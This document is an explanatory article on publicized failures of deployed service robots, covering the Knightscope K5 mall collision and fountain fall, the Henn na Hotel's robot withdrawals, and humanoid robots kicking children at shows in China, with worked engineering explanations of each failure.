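# Publicized failures of deployed service robots and what they show about robustness in the open world

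## How service robots work and what robustness in the open world means

A service robot does useful work for people outside factory production. It may patrol a shopping mall, carry groceries along a sidewalk, clean an airport floor or hand out keys at a hotel. Since 2016, some of these robots have failed in public by knocking people down, falling into water, running a red light, driving through glass or stopping on a railway line. These incidents are relevant to open-world robustness, the ability to keep working safely in conditions the designers did not list or control.

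The formal definition of a service robot is wider than the everyday one. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines it in its robotics vocabulary as a robot that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment", dropping the 2012 edition's exclusion of industrial automation. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, found this unhelpful for counting and continued to sort robots by the job they do (*World Robotics*, 2025). Under the IFR's scheme, warehouse accidents can involve either service robots, such as wheeled carriers, or industrial robots, such as arms that pack or palletize goods.

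### Four settings

The incidents come from security, delivery, hospitality and warehouses. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots (those run by a trained operator) in 2025, 24% more than the year before. Moving goods was by far the largest use, with 117,000 robots for transport and logistics, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Hospitality came second in 2024, with more than 42,000 sold, 11% fewer than in 2023, according to I-Connect007's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*.

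Shipments are a poor guide to how many robots are working on a given day. Serve Robotics, an American company that delivers restaurant food by sidewalk robot, had a fleet of over 2,000 at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, an annual report to investors. Serve Robotics (2026) reported that an average of 792 robots a day made deliveries in the second quarter of 2026, including robots working inside hospitals. The difference matters when measuring exposure, meaning the miles, hours or deliveries over which someone counts incidents. Dividing a year's accidents by 2,000 robots when about 800 were working would make the accident rate per working robot look two and a half times lower than it is.

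Companies also move their fleets. Starship Technologies, whose six-wheeled delivery robots became common at American universities, is leaving US campuses and cutting a fifth of its staff to focus on groceries and hot food, according to *Starship сокращает пятую часть сотрудников и уходит из университетов США* (2026) in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости.

### One trip by a sidewalk robot

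Serve's robots start the day at a depot near the area they cover. When an order comes in, a robot drives to the restaurant and waits outside while staff load the food. It then drives to the customer, who meets it at the curb and unlocks the lid with a phone. While the robot drives, its software repeats a loop many times a minute, with some steps running many times a second. It reads the sensors, works out where the robot is, picks out people and objects, estimates where they will go next, chooses a path, and sends commands to the motors and brakes. An error early in the loop carries through to the end, because the software can steer the robot around only what it has detected.

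Different sensors have different weaknesses. A camera records color and shape, so it is the sensor that can read a traffic light, but a single camera does not measure distance, and darkness, glare and reflections degrade the picture. If Starship's account is right, this sensitivity to lighting led to a collision in Tallinn in October 2026. Its robot entered a crossing on red, and the company blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

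Lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and timing its return. Clean glass lets most of that light through or reflects it away from the sensor, so a window can register as open space. Very dark surfaces return little light, and fog scatters it. Ultrasonic sensors measure distance with sound instead. They detect glass well when they face it squarely, but they reach only a few meters, their beam is too wide to locate an object exactly, and soft clothing absorbs much of the pulse. Radar works in darkness and rain but gives a coarse picture.

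Makers therefore want several kinds of sensor, but each kind adds cost. Starship lists twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensors, which, like lidar, measure distance by timing light. Its engineers told The Robot Report that they left out lidar to keep deliveries cheap, although it would make understanding the surroundings "much easier", but Serve does use it.

Next the robot has to find its own position. Satellite positioning can be off by several meters between tall buildings, an error that could put a sidewalk robot in traffic. So the software compares sensor readings with a map the company made beforehand. Starship's map is detailed enough to include curb cuts, the small ramps where sidewalk meets road, according to ASME's *Using Robots to Deliver the Goods*. Starship also marks the places where its robots may cross a street, and they cross nowhere else. Starship's *What can we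 help you with?* gives the resulting accuracy as "down to the inch" but doesn't say in what surroundings.

A prebuilt map shows the street as it was on the day of the survey. If a crew digs a trench overnight, the robot has only its sensors to detect it. Lidar helps because one sensor can locate the robot and build a new three-dimensional map as it drives, as the lidar maker Ouster points out in Vision Systems Design's *mobile robots use machine vision to deliver food*.

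Neural networks then pick out people, cars and dogs in the images. A battery-powered robot cannot carry the most powerful graphics processors, which limits how many images it can process per second. Starship's engineers cited Mask R-CNN, a 2017 detector that ran at about 5 frames per second. Detectors have become much faster since, but at that rate a robot moving at 4 miles per hour, Starship's usual speed, covers 36 centimeters between frames. At 11 miles per hour, the top speed of Serve's newest model, it covers almost a meter.

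Predicting people is harder than detecting them, because they react to the robot while it is reacting to them. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot stops in the path of a couple and a mother with her child. They stop too. After a few seconds they walk around it, but the robot then sets off into the mother's new path, and she has to pull the child along to get past. In another, a robot heads for a gap in a café queue. The customers step apart to let it through, but it wiggles in place, then turns and goes around them.

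These robots could move around the airport without hitting anybody, but they had no understanding of queues or of the signal a person sends by stepping aside. Brown and colleagues chose the clips because they showed such trouble clearly, so the clips can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

The planner uses the predictions to compare possible paths, typically scoring each for progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles. If every path comes too close to somebody, as can happen in a dense crowd, the robot freezes. At one airport gate, a robot was cleaning an empty floor when a plane began to unload. The robot got stuck among the passengers until the cleaning supervisor drove it out by hand.

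Braking is simple physics, and it explains why speed matters so much. The stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes bite and *a* the deceleration. Suppose the delay is 0.3 seconds and the robot slows by 3 meters per second every second (round numbers, for illustration). From 4 miles per hour it stops in about 1.1 meters. From 11 it needs about 5.5. The energy in a collision also grows with the square of the speed, so the same robot hits about seven and a half times as hard. Serve advertises "fail-safe mechanical braking" and improved emergency braking on its faster model. Starship relies partly on its robots being slow and fairly light, at about 38 kilograms without cargo.

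When the software cannot resolve a situation, a remote operator, who watches or steers the robot from elsewhere, can step in. Serve Robotics says its supervisors follow the fleet through mobile connections and live video, and help at intersections or wherever a robot cannot get through. If that fails, someone drives out to fetch the robot.

It is less clear how closely people watch the robots. Starship describes its robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant". The University of New Mexico's page for campus customers, *How do robots know where they're going?*, says only that a human *can* monitor them and take control at any time, and that the aim is 99% autonomous operation. An operator who is already watching may catch a mistake the robot has not detected, while one who waits for a call depends on the robot to detect it. If the 99% refers to time, the remaining 1% of a twelve-hour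 day is about seven minutes, and going by Serve's description, those minutes fall disproportionately at crossings and blocked paths, where mistakes have the worst consequences. Serve lists human supervision and connectivity problems, along with automation, among the possible causes of injury.

Some newer robots replace much of this chain of separate modules with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The robot version, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers can teach one such system many jobs, but they may have fewer intermediate results for finding which step went wrong.

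### Terms for what goes wrong

The examples in this passage are invented. A robot's *operating conditions*, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the places, weather, light, speeds and kinds of people for which a company designs and approves it, for example dry sidewalks in daylight at walking pace. A company can make a robot safer by narrowing these conditions, and this is often sensible, but it doesn't make the robot more robust. After the Tallinn collision, Starship did something similar by routing its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

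An *edge case* is a rare situation that development and testing did not cover, such as a man in a suit of mirrors stepping in front of the robot. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, a detector trained on summer pictures from California might be used in Minnesota in January, when most people wear long padded coats. Unlike the man in mirrors, the coats are common, so they can raise the error rate on ordinary trips.

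Makers guard against both with backups, but backups are open to *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. A splash of mud can cover both the camera and the ultrasonic sensor mounted beside it. Suppose each sensor fails on one trip in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together on one trip in a million. But if mud covers the pair on one trip in ten thousand, the risk of losing both is at least a hundred times that. A remote operator and an emergency stop command that share one mobile connection can also be lost together.

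A robot's *safe state* is the condition it falls back to when something goes wrong, usually standing still. For example, a robot with an overheating motor stops in a corridor and turns on its lights. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the robot is, and a robot that has lost track of its position may be unable to determine this.

### Closed and open settings

Adapting the surroundings to the robot removes much of the difficulty. IFR distinguishes settings by who may cross the robot's path. In a warehouse without public access, the supplier can expect that everyone nearby "knows about the dos and don'ts". The owner can also level the floor, fix the lighting and keep visitors out. Where the public has access, the robot must allow for untrained people who may do something unsafe, and outdoors it may also have to take part in street traffic. Indoor transport without the public was the most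 important class of logistics robot sold in 2024, so the robots that most people meet and film are a minority of the logistics robots sold.

A closed setting keeps out surprises from the street, but a battery can still be faulty, and a worker can still enter a machine's reach while it is running. Many places are neither fully open nor fully closed. Serve's hospital robots, for example, ride elevators and open doors with badge readers in buildings full of patients and visitors. At the airport, the cleaners preferred to run their robots at night, when the gates were quieter, which made an open setting a little more closed.

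No one can fully control conditions on a public street. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) draws on a combined 42 years of deploying research robots in public places. The researchers write that every site is different and no preparation covers everything. For example, small wheels that run well on a museum's marble floor are a poor choice for a cobbled square. They also found that they could have avoided many of their own failures had they known what a colleague on the team already knew. Journals give researchers little reason to write up failures, so groups repeat each other's mistakes.

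That complicates the idea of a *foreseeable failure*, meaning a kind of failure that standards, research or earlier incidents had already described. A danger may be common knowledge among experienced engineers without appearing in any document that a newcomer or a court could cite.

### Which incidents count as cases

An incident qualifies as a case if it has a date, a named system and an explanation from the maker, an authority or a court filing. The Tallinn collision qualifies because it happened on 26 October 2026, the robot was Starship's, and the company gave an explanation. An undated clip of an unidentified robot rolling into a canal does not qualify, even if it has been widely viewed.

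Some explanations deserve more weight than others. A maker usually holds the sensor logs but also has the most to lose from what they show. A plaintiff's filing contains allegations that the other side may dispute, and many suits settle before anyone tests those allegations. An investigating authority has less at stake, but authorities publish no findings on most sidewalk and shopping-mall incidents. The rule also favors failures that happened in front of witnesses, at companies that answer reporters, which is one of several gaps in the public record.

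## The Knightscope K5 security robot at a California mall and a Washington fountain

Two of the earliest widely publicized failures of service robots involved the K5, a security robot made by Knightscope, a company then based in Mountain View, California. In July 2016 a K5 collided with a toddler at a shopping mall near Stanford University. A year later another K5 fell down some steps into a fountain in Washington, D.C.

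### The robot

The K5 is a rounded cone about 5 feet tall and 3 feet wide that weighs 300 pounds (136 kilograms). According to Durham's Carnegie Mellon University profile, *New "K"night Watchman*, it patrols for two to three hours, then drives itself to a dock to charge for half an hour. It usually moves at about 1 mile per hour, roughly a third of walking pace. A news report collected by the AI Incident Database gives its top speed as 5 kilometers per hour.

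Knightscope (2016) counted nearly 30 sensors on each robot, including laser rangefinders and sonar, with ranges from less than an inch to over 300 feet. The K5 combines lidar, radar and video to drive, according to Ars Technica's *Security guard robot ends it all by throwing itself* (2017). Much of the other equipment is for security work, including a thermal camera, microphones and software that can read up to 1,500 license plates a minute.

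The K5 can record and raise alerts, but it cannot detain anybody, so a person has to respond. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Knightscope K5 robot*, police forces can send its video to 911 dispatchers, and Knightscope's own analysts monitor the video for clients, such as apartment complexes, that have nobody to do it around the clock. Even a K5 that drives perfectly is therefore useless as a guard if nobody responds to its alerts.

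### The collision at Stanford Shopping Center

On the afternoon of 7 July 2016, Tiffany Teng and her husband were walking through the mall with their 16-month-old son a few steps ahead. Teng said that a K5 drove straight into the boy, hit his head, knocked him down and kept going over his right foot. She said in WTVR's *Mom watches in horror as 300-pound mall robot runs over her son* (2016) that she pushed against the robot with all her strength but could not stop it. Her husband pulled the boy out.

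In Knightscope's own account, published six days after the collision, the child left his parents and ran toward the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then "ran backwards directly into the front quarter of the machine", the robot stopped, and he fell. Once his parents had picked him up and the path was clear, the robot resumed patrolling. Knightscope apologized for what it called a "freakish accident" and invited the family to its headquarters.

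Both sides agree that the boy touched the robot, fell, and got a scrape and some swelling. X-rays showed no fracture. The two sides disagree about who ran into whom and whether the robot kept moving.

Teng replied that her son could not run backwards. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, Knightscope vice president Stacy Stephens gave a more believable description of the robot's video, in which the boy runs toward the robot, looks back at his parents, and then runs into it. But in this account the robot had already stopped before the boy reached it, and so could not have driven over his foot, whereas in the written report it stopped when he hit it.

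Stephens also pointed out that the robot had logged no vibration alert or motor fault, as it would have if it had run something over. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by Knightscope's own account a child collided with the robot and fell to the ground, and the vibration sensor registered nothing. The lack of an alert therefore can't rule out another contact. Teng thought that the camera angles might not have captured everything.

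She also said a mall guard had told her that a robot had hit another child that same week. This is hearsay, and Knightscope said it had received no other report. The mall's owner, Simon Property Group, docked its robots while it investigated and declined to say whether there had been another accident. In its defense, Knightscope cited 25,000 miles and 35,000 hours of operation without a reported incident, but that record covers only incidents that someone reports to the company.

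### Why a toddler is hard to detect and predict

WTVR reported that the boy's small size "appeared to confuse" the robot, but neither Knightscope's account nor Teng's establishes this. If Knightscope is right that the K5 steered around the boy, it detected him but failed to predict his movement. If Teng is right, the robot may never have detected him or may have lost track of him as he came close.

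A robot can lose a small child at close range because of simple geometry. Suppose a lidar sits 1.2 meters above the floor and its lowest beam points 15 degrees downward (invented figures, not the K5's). At a distance *r*, the lidar detects nothing below a height of

$$h = 1.2 - r\tan 15^\circ$$

A 16-month-old is about 80 centimeters tall. The lidar would detect the top of his head from 2 meters away but lose him at about 1.5 meters, whereas an adult would stay in view as they approached. Short-range sensors lower on the body can fill the gap, provided they cover every direction and the software treats a faint, low echo as a person. A camera system trained mostly on pictures of adults may also miss a toddler, because toddlers have different proportions and are often half hidden behind a parent's legs.

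A common way to predict people's movements is to assume that each person will keep moving at about the same speed and in about the same direction. This works tolerably for an adult crossing a mall but badly for a toddler, who may run toward something interesting, stop suddenly, turn around and fall over within a few seconds. Teng remarked that the K5 looked like R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot, and had no sign telling children to keep away. A robot that attracts children will encounter more of this erratic movement than a plain one.

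Slow driving gives a child only limited protection. Under the same illustrative braking figures as for the sidewalk robots, a K5 moving at 1 mile per hour stops in about 17 centimeters and a little under half a second. A toddler running at 1.5 meters per second covers almost 70 centimeters in that time. The robot can't prevent every collision, but it can be standing still when one happens. Stopping is safer than veering, which keeps the wheels turning beside a child who may change direction again. The K5 is some thirteen times as heavy as the child, so the weight on its wheels is a greater danger than its speed.

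### The fall at Washington Harbour

Washington Harbour is a complex of offices, shops and restaurants on the Georgetown waterfront. Its property manager, MRP Realty, brought in a K5 in July 2017, and people there called it Steve. Bisnow's *Suicide Robot* (2017) gives the fullest timeline. Early in the week before the fall, Knightscope engineers walked the robot around the complex to map its route. On Friday, 14 July, MRP's managers and guards trained with it. The robot first set out without the engineers at about 8 a.m. on Monday the 17th. The first report of a problem came at 2:19 p.m.

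USA Today's *Security robot drowns in a fountain* (2017) describes the robot as still "preparing to be fully autonomous in the coming days". Bisnow's account draws on an interview with Allison Johnson, MRP's director of property management, and is more specific and probably better. Either way, the robot had been on the site for about a week.

MRP interviewed witnesses, checked its outdoor cameras and found that nobody had pushed the robot. It had left its mapped route, gone down the steps and landed in the water. Johnson did not know why, but suggested a programming error or the weather. Some coverage then attributed the unexplained departure to a choice by the robot. Engadget's *Drowned security robot wasn't a victim of foul play* reasoned that it must have "made a decision to veer off the beaten path".

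Later that month Knightscope finished its investigation and blamed a skid on loose brick paving. Stephens told Robitzski, in *'Suicidal Robot' Investigation Finds There was 'No Foul Play'*, that the robot's "wheel slip algorithm" had failed to detect the skid, which made the "cliff identification system not suitable for that instance". In other words, the software missed the skid, and the system that should have kept the robot away from the steps did not work. Knightscope was investigating its own product, but its finding is unflattering to the company and fits the camera evidence that nobody touched the robot.

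### How a skid can lead to a fall

Besides comparing its sensor readings with a map, a robot can track its position by odometry, which means working out its movement from how far its wheels have turned. The K5 of that time had a powered wheel on each side. For such a robot the basic equations are

$$\Delta s = \frac{s_R + s_L}{2}, \qquad \Delta\theta = \frac{s_R - s_L}{b}$$

where *s*<sub>R</sub> and *s*<sub>L</sub> are the distances that the right and left wheels have rolled, *b* is the distance between them, Δ*s* is how far the robot has moved, and Δ*θ* is how far it has turned, in radians.

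The equations assume that the wheels grip. Suppose the wheels are 60 centimeters apart, and the right one spins an extra 5 centimeters on a loose brick without pushing the robot forward. The software then computes a left turn of nearly 5 degrees that never happened, and steers right to correct it. If nothing else fixes the error, the robot is about 80 centimeters off its route after another 10 meters, while its software still estimates that it is on the route. On a bystander's video, this would look like an unexplained swerve.

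Engineers guard against errors from wheel slip by comparing the wheel readings with measurements that don't depend on grip, such as those from a gyroscope or from matching laser scans to the map. If the wheels indicate a turn and the gyroscope does not, the software can discard the wheel reading. A slow, slight skid is harder to detect because the readings differ only slightly, and vibration from brick paving can mask the difference.

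Steps and water are a separate problem because most obstacle detection looks for solid objects in the robot's path. At the top of a staircase, where the floor drops away, a sensor that points straight ahead detects only a clear path. The robot needs a sensor that points down at the floor in front of it. The beam returns from a known distance on level ground, but at an edge the distance suddenly grows or the echo disappears.

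A missing laser return is ambiguous, however, because still water and wet floors can both reflect a slanting beam away from the sensor, much as glass does. If the software treated every weak return as a cliff, the robot would stop at each puddle, but if it ignored weak returns, the robot could drive into a pond.

Stephens's one-sentence explanation leaves open how the skid defeated the cliff system, and there are two natural readings. The first is that the robot lost track of its position. Its map could have marked the steps as forbidden, but that would not have kept the robot away from them if its position estimate was wrong. Software that combines several floor readings into one picture would also have combined them incorrectly. One skid would then have disabled both protections, a common-cause failure.

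The other explanation is that the robot detected the edge but could not stop. On the illustrative figures, a K5 at top speed would need about 0.7 meters to stop with good grip, and about 2.4 meters if loose brick cut its braking to a sixth. A floor sensor that detects the edge from 1 meter away would therefore prevent a fall only when grip is good. A low curb or a row of posts at the top of the steps would have helped under either explanation, since these barriers don't depend on the robot's software.

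Knightscope thanked the complex for providing "real-world scenarios beyond what can be tested in the lab", although a test yard can include loose brick. MRP had treated the first weeks as a trial from the start, and its spokesperson told Vice that this phase was a chance to "implement, vet, and remediate any bugs in the system". The trial therefore took place around tenants and tourists, on a site with steps and open water.

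A replacement K5, called Rosie, began training at the complex two days after the fall. A Daily Herald reporter followed it over the same kind of uneven brick and around the fountain, and wrote the piece in the robot's voice. MRP's head of security said that no human controlled the robot's movements on patrol. Some years later, Knightscope moved the K5's powered wheels to the front and put a pair of castors at the back. Uncrewed Systems presents this change as a way of coping with varied ground and doesn't mention the fountain.

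### The jokes and the memorial

Photographs of the robot lying in the water spread within hours. "We were promised flying cars, instead we got suicidal robots," wrote Bilal Farooqui, who worked in the building. Peter W. Singer, who writes about robots and war, called steps "our best defense against the Robopocalypse" (WTXL, 2017). Office workers covered the robot's charging pad with flowers, tissues and pictures from its short time in service, according to Atlas Obscura's *The Memorial Honoring the Robot That Drowned Itself* (2017).

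Knightscope joined in, issuing a statement in the robot's name that complained there had been no "no swimming" sign, and opening a Twitter account for it. A year earlier, after a child was hurt, the company had formally apologized. In *Security Robots Are Just Entertainment* (2017), the trade publication IPVM concluded from the change of tone that Knightscope was selling an amusement. It argued that people would have responded seriously to a real security system that failed so badly.

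That was unfair as a judgment on the engineering, since a product can be both funny and useful. But the jokes made the fall look more harmless than it was. Nobody was hurt because nobody was in the way when the 136-kilogram robot fell down a public staircase on a summer afternoon. Stories about the robot's despair also left little room to discuss wheel slip.

### Later deployments and the security the robots were meant to provide

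Since then, the best-known complaints about the K5 have been less about its driving than about what clients got for their money. Huntington Park, a city in Los Angeles County, used one for its police. City officials noted less crime and more arrests in the area it patrolled, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Without a similar site for comparison, this is weak evidence that the robot reduced crime. The city also appears in *What the Watchbot Sees*, an account of contracts and emails that the news site OneZero obtained through a public records request. Those documents concern how much information the robots can gather about people, a worry that arises when the robots work as intended.

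In New York, Mayor Eric Adams put a K5 on the overnight shift at the Times Square subway station. The city let the pilot lapse in 2024, by which time the robot was sitting unused in an empty storefront, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. City leaders did not answer questions about why they had not renewed the pilot, so its end can't be attributed to either poor driving or poor security.

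San Antonio's airport tried a K5 for a month in 2024 and then turned down a one-year lease at $21,000. Ana Flores, a spokesperson, said that the robot had trouble finding its way around. She also described failures at the job itself, saying that the robot struggled with communication and with scanning badges, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded.

The badge trouble is also the closest case to misidentification in 404 Media's investigation. Flores did not say whether the robot accepted the wrong badges or failed to read the right ones. The investigation describes no case of a K5 mistaking an innocent person for a suspect. Such an error is possible, since the robots read license plates and can alert guards to people on a watch list, but the client, the company and the person stopped could easily be the only ones who know about it.

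The clearest figures come from Dublin, Ohio, where a K5 patrolled a parking garage from 25 July 2025 until the city ended the program on 12 May 2026. Vugrincic (2026) reported in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that the robot identified no criminal incidents and helped with no arrests. The city had also paid for a second robot, for a park, that never went into service. The whole experiment cost $67,548 after an expected refund, well above the average American security guard's pay of roughly $40,000 a year, although a robot can cover more hours than one guard.

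Zero incidents is hard to interpret on its own. The robot may have missed crimes, deterred them, or patrolled a garage where little happened. The city had the local knowledge to judge, and concluded that the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs".

Dublin was not unusual. Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that worked with 404 Media, found 21 deployments of security robots from several makers since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations. The list of 21 is surely incomplete, because Knightscope alone said in 2017 that it was working with 24 clients. Reporters can find a city's contract far more easily than a warehouse owner's, so the 13 endings show that public bodies often gave up on these robots but are much weaker evidence about private clients.

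Knightscope has grown, at least in revenue. Its *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026) lists 434 clients in 42 states and more than 4.4 million hours of autonomous operation, over a hundred times the total it cited after the Stanford collision. But most of the recent revenue growth comes from human guards. In 2026 the company bought Event Risk, a firm that supplies them, and second-quarter revenue rose to $9.0 million from $2.7 million a year before, an increase Knightscope (2026) attributed to the guard business. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, told 404 Media that technology "cannot do everything" and neither can people, but that combining them can be very powerful.

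The company is still losing money, with a net loss of $11.8 million in the third quarter of 2026. It has begun manufacturing the K7, a four-wheeled successor for outdoor use, and planned to deploy the first ones by the end of the year. On 2 December 2026, Knightscope (2026) announced that it would cut its operating cash costs by about $24 million a year.

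## Japan's robot-staffed hotel and humanoid robots performing near guests

Several of Knightscope's clients gave up their robots because the robots did too little work, and by January 2019 a hotel in western Japan had reached the same conclusion about its own. The Henn na ("strange") Hotel in Sasebo opened in 2015 next to a theme park, in a rural area with a severe shortage of workers. Guinness World Records recognized it as the world's first robot hotel. It started with about 80 robots and grew to 243, then withdrew more than half of them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* (2019).

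These failures were mostly irritating rather than dangerous, but the hotel's manager, its owner and several guests described them in unusual detail.

### What each robot failed to do

Every room had a doll-shaped assistant called Churi, which could make small talk and adjust the heating and lights on request. When Yoshihisa Ishikawa stayed for one night, Churi woke him every few hours by saying "Sorry, I couldn't catch that" and asking him to repeat his request. He wasn't sure how to turn it off, and by 6 a.m. he had worked out that his heavy snoring was the cause.

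Other guests asked Churi when the theme park opened and couldn't get a useful answer. In 2017, Atsushi Nishiguchi lost patience with it and wanted to phone reception, but his room had no phone because Churi was supposed to handle guests' requests. He called the hotel's main number from his cell phone instead. With a room phone as a backup, the weak voice assistant would have been only a nuisance.

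The main concierge robot failed for a similar reason. It couldn't answer guests' questions about flight schedules and sights in nearby cities, and by 2019 a person was usually in the lobby to help guests. The law firm Reed Smith also lists accents and unusual terms among the things the hotel's robots couldn't handle.

Two velociraptor robots ran the check-in desk, but a member of staff had to come and copy foreign guests' passports. The hotel had hoped its robots would attract foreign tourists, but the more it attracted, the more often staff had to help at check-in.

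Two luggage carriers could reach only about two dozen of the hotel's more than 100 rooms because they needed flat floors and could malfunction if they got wet on the way to the annex buildings. One guest recalled that they were slow and noisy and got stuck trying to pass each other. A visitor in mid-2016 found that about half of the small robots in the lobby's dance troupe appeared to be broken or out of charge.

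One machine, a huge mechanical arm that moves luggage in and out of storage boxes, worked well. It also had the easiest job, because the boxes stay in place and the arm doesn't have to answer guests' questions, such as ones about flights.

### How a snore becomes a request

The sentence that woke Ishikawa suggests what went wrong, though this explanation is inferred from how voice assistants usually work and is not a finding about Churi. The microphone is always on, and a small program first determines whether a sound is someone speaking to the device. If so, the software records until the sound stops and passes the recording to a recognizer, which turns it into words. Another program then matches the words to something the device can do.

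Churi's reply is typical of a system that has accepted a sound as speech and then found no request in it. The software's mistake was to accept the snore as speech. The later steps were right to find no request in it.

Snoring passes that first test more easily than most sounds. Like a voice, it comes from vibrating tissue in the airway, and its pitch can overlap with a man's speaking voice. It also comes in bursts of a second or two separated by quiet, much like a series of short commands. Many assistants guard against stray sounds by waiting for a wake word, such as "Alexa", but a device that responds to anything speech-like lacks this protection.

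A detector of this kind gives each sound a score and responds when the score passes a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that one snore passes and *N* the number of snores in a night. The expected number of false triggers is *Np*, and the chance of an undisturbed night is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

Someone who snores for half of a seven-hour night, at 15 breaths a minute, produces about 3,150 snores. If the detector wrongly accepts one snore in a thousand, it wakes the guest about three times a night, which is close to what Ishikawa described. The guest has only a 4% chance of sleeping through. A developer who tested the same detector on a hundred recorded snores would have a 90% chance of seeing no errors.

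The formula treats each snore as independent, which is too simple. One person's snores resemble each other, so most guests may never trigger the device while a few trigger it all night. That would fit the reports. Reed Smith writes of "guests" with this complaint, but Ishikawa is the only one The Wall Street Journal names.

The problem repeats because the device doesn't take earlier false triggers into account. Each time the guest wakes, goes back to sleep and starts snoring again, the software applies the same threshold to the same sound. A simple rule would break the loop by keeping the device silent after two "requests" in a row that contain no words, until somebody touches it. Raising the threshold would also help, but the device would then miss more quiet requests, and Churi was already failing guests when they were awake.

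### Why more robots meant more work

The hotel wanted its robots to make up for a shortage of workers, but it ended up paying its human staff more overtime. Takeyoshi Oe, the general manager, said the problems accumulated when early enthusiasm led the hotel to add many more robots for entertainment. One employee said work became easier after the robot withdrawals because guests no longer kept calling for help with the robots. Hotel Management's *Japan’s Henn na Hotel fires half its robot workforce* (2019) also reported that the experiment had reduced neither costs nor workload.

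The arithmetic is unforgiving. The minutes of human work that a robot saves in a day are roughly

$$W = n(s - fc) - m$$

where *n* is the number of tasks, *s* the minutes each task would take a person, *f* the share of tasks that fail, *c* the minutes a person spends putting a failure right (including doing the job by hand), and *m* the minutes of charging, cleaning and repair. Suppose a robot gets 20 requests a day, each worth two minutes, that a failure costs ten minutes, and that upkeep takes 15 (all invented figures). A perfect robot saves 25 minutes a day. One that fails an eighth of the time saves nothing, and anything worse creates work. Seven successes out of eight would look fine in a demonstration.

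A dancing robot dog in the lobby saves the staff no work, so it can only add to it. If each of the roughly 160 robots the hotel added needed five minutes of attention a day, the total would be over 13 hours, or nearly two full shifts. Partial coverage makes the problem worse, because if luggage robots reach only a quarter of the rooms, the hotel still has to keep a porter on shift for the rest.

In fairness to the hotel, this formula leaves out the value of entertainment, and the robots also aged. Churi served for four years, while guests compared it with Siri and Alexa. The owner, Hideo Sawada, had not given up on a hotel without human staff, but he had learned that in some places robots "aren't needed—or just annoy people". The chain's newer branches used only the robots that had proved useful.

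Other businesses have since had the same problem. *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites field observations of coffee robots in Japan, where workers ran into errors often, in many cases daily, and had to work out repairs on their own. In Shanghai, six humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robots from the company AgiBot worked a livestreamed 24-hour shift in a convenience store. They completed 1,730 tasks, about one every five minutes for each robot, according to Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired as Two Humanoid Workers Fail* (2026). Two of the six failed their assessments after struggling with cleaning and inventory. These robots could do far more than those at the Henn na Hotel, but whether they saved work depends on how much time people spent helping them as well as how many tasks they completed.

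### Humanoid robots in front of crowds

Unlike Churi, which could disturb a guest's sleep, the humanoids that now dance and perform martial arts in Chinese malls, parks and museums can kick people. They have also become cheap. One leading maker's humanoid cost 99,000 yuan (about $14,000) in 2025, and some new models cost less than 10,000 yuan, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). An amusement park manager, whom the magazine calls Huang Nan, said that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business, because a complete beginner can easily learn to run one by remote control.

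Understanding an accident at such a show requires knowing what determined the robot's movement. The robot may have played back a preprogrammed routine, followed a remote operator's commands, or used a learned policy, a neural network trained to pick actions from sensor readings. These can overlap, for example when an operator presses a button to trigger a stored kick.

The best documented case happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. A kindergarten group was standing around a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree when the robot's foot hit a five-year-old girl on the upper lip. Her mother, who later watched the surveillance video, said the robot approached under a staff member's control, took two steps forward, raised its leg and spun. The girl lost four baby teeth, two of them during later treatment, and needed three stitches, according to 紫牛新闻's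 *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026).

The museum attributed the kick to the robot's remote operator, who worked for its contractor Anda Chuangzhan. It said he had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The contractor deferred to the museum on the cause. It is unclear whether the operator started a stored kick too close to the children or sent a command he didn't intend. The robot's logs might show which, but the mother said nobody had produced them or the operator's training records, despite repeated requests.

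The museum added that the robot was rehearsing, not giving a scheduled show. That is a poor defense, because small children were standing around it with no barrier, warning line or attendant to keep them back, according to the family. The family settled in August 2026 on undisclosed terms. The museum's Unitree shows continued, usually with dancing and simple gestures, as 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026) reported.

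A more famous but less well understood kick occurred on 1 June 2026 at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, Xinjiang. A humanoid in a blue clown wig performed a roundhouse kick and hit a boy in the stomach. He doubled over in pain but was reportedly not seriously hurt. His mother complained that staff were slow to respond, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026), and the parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

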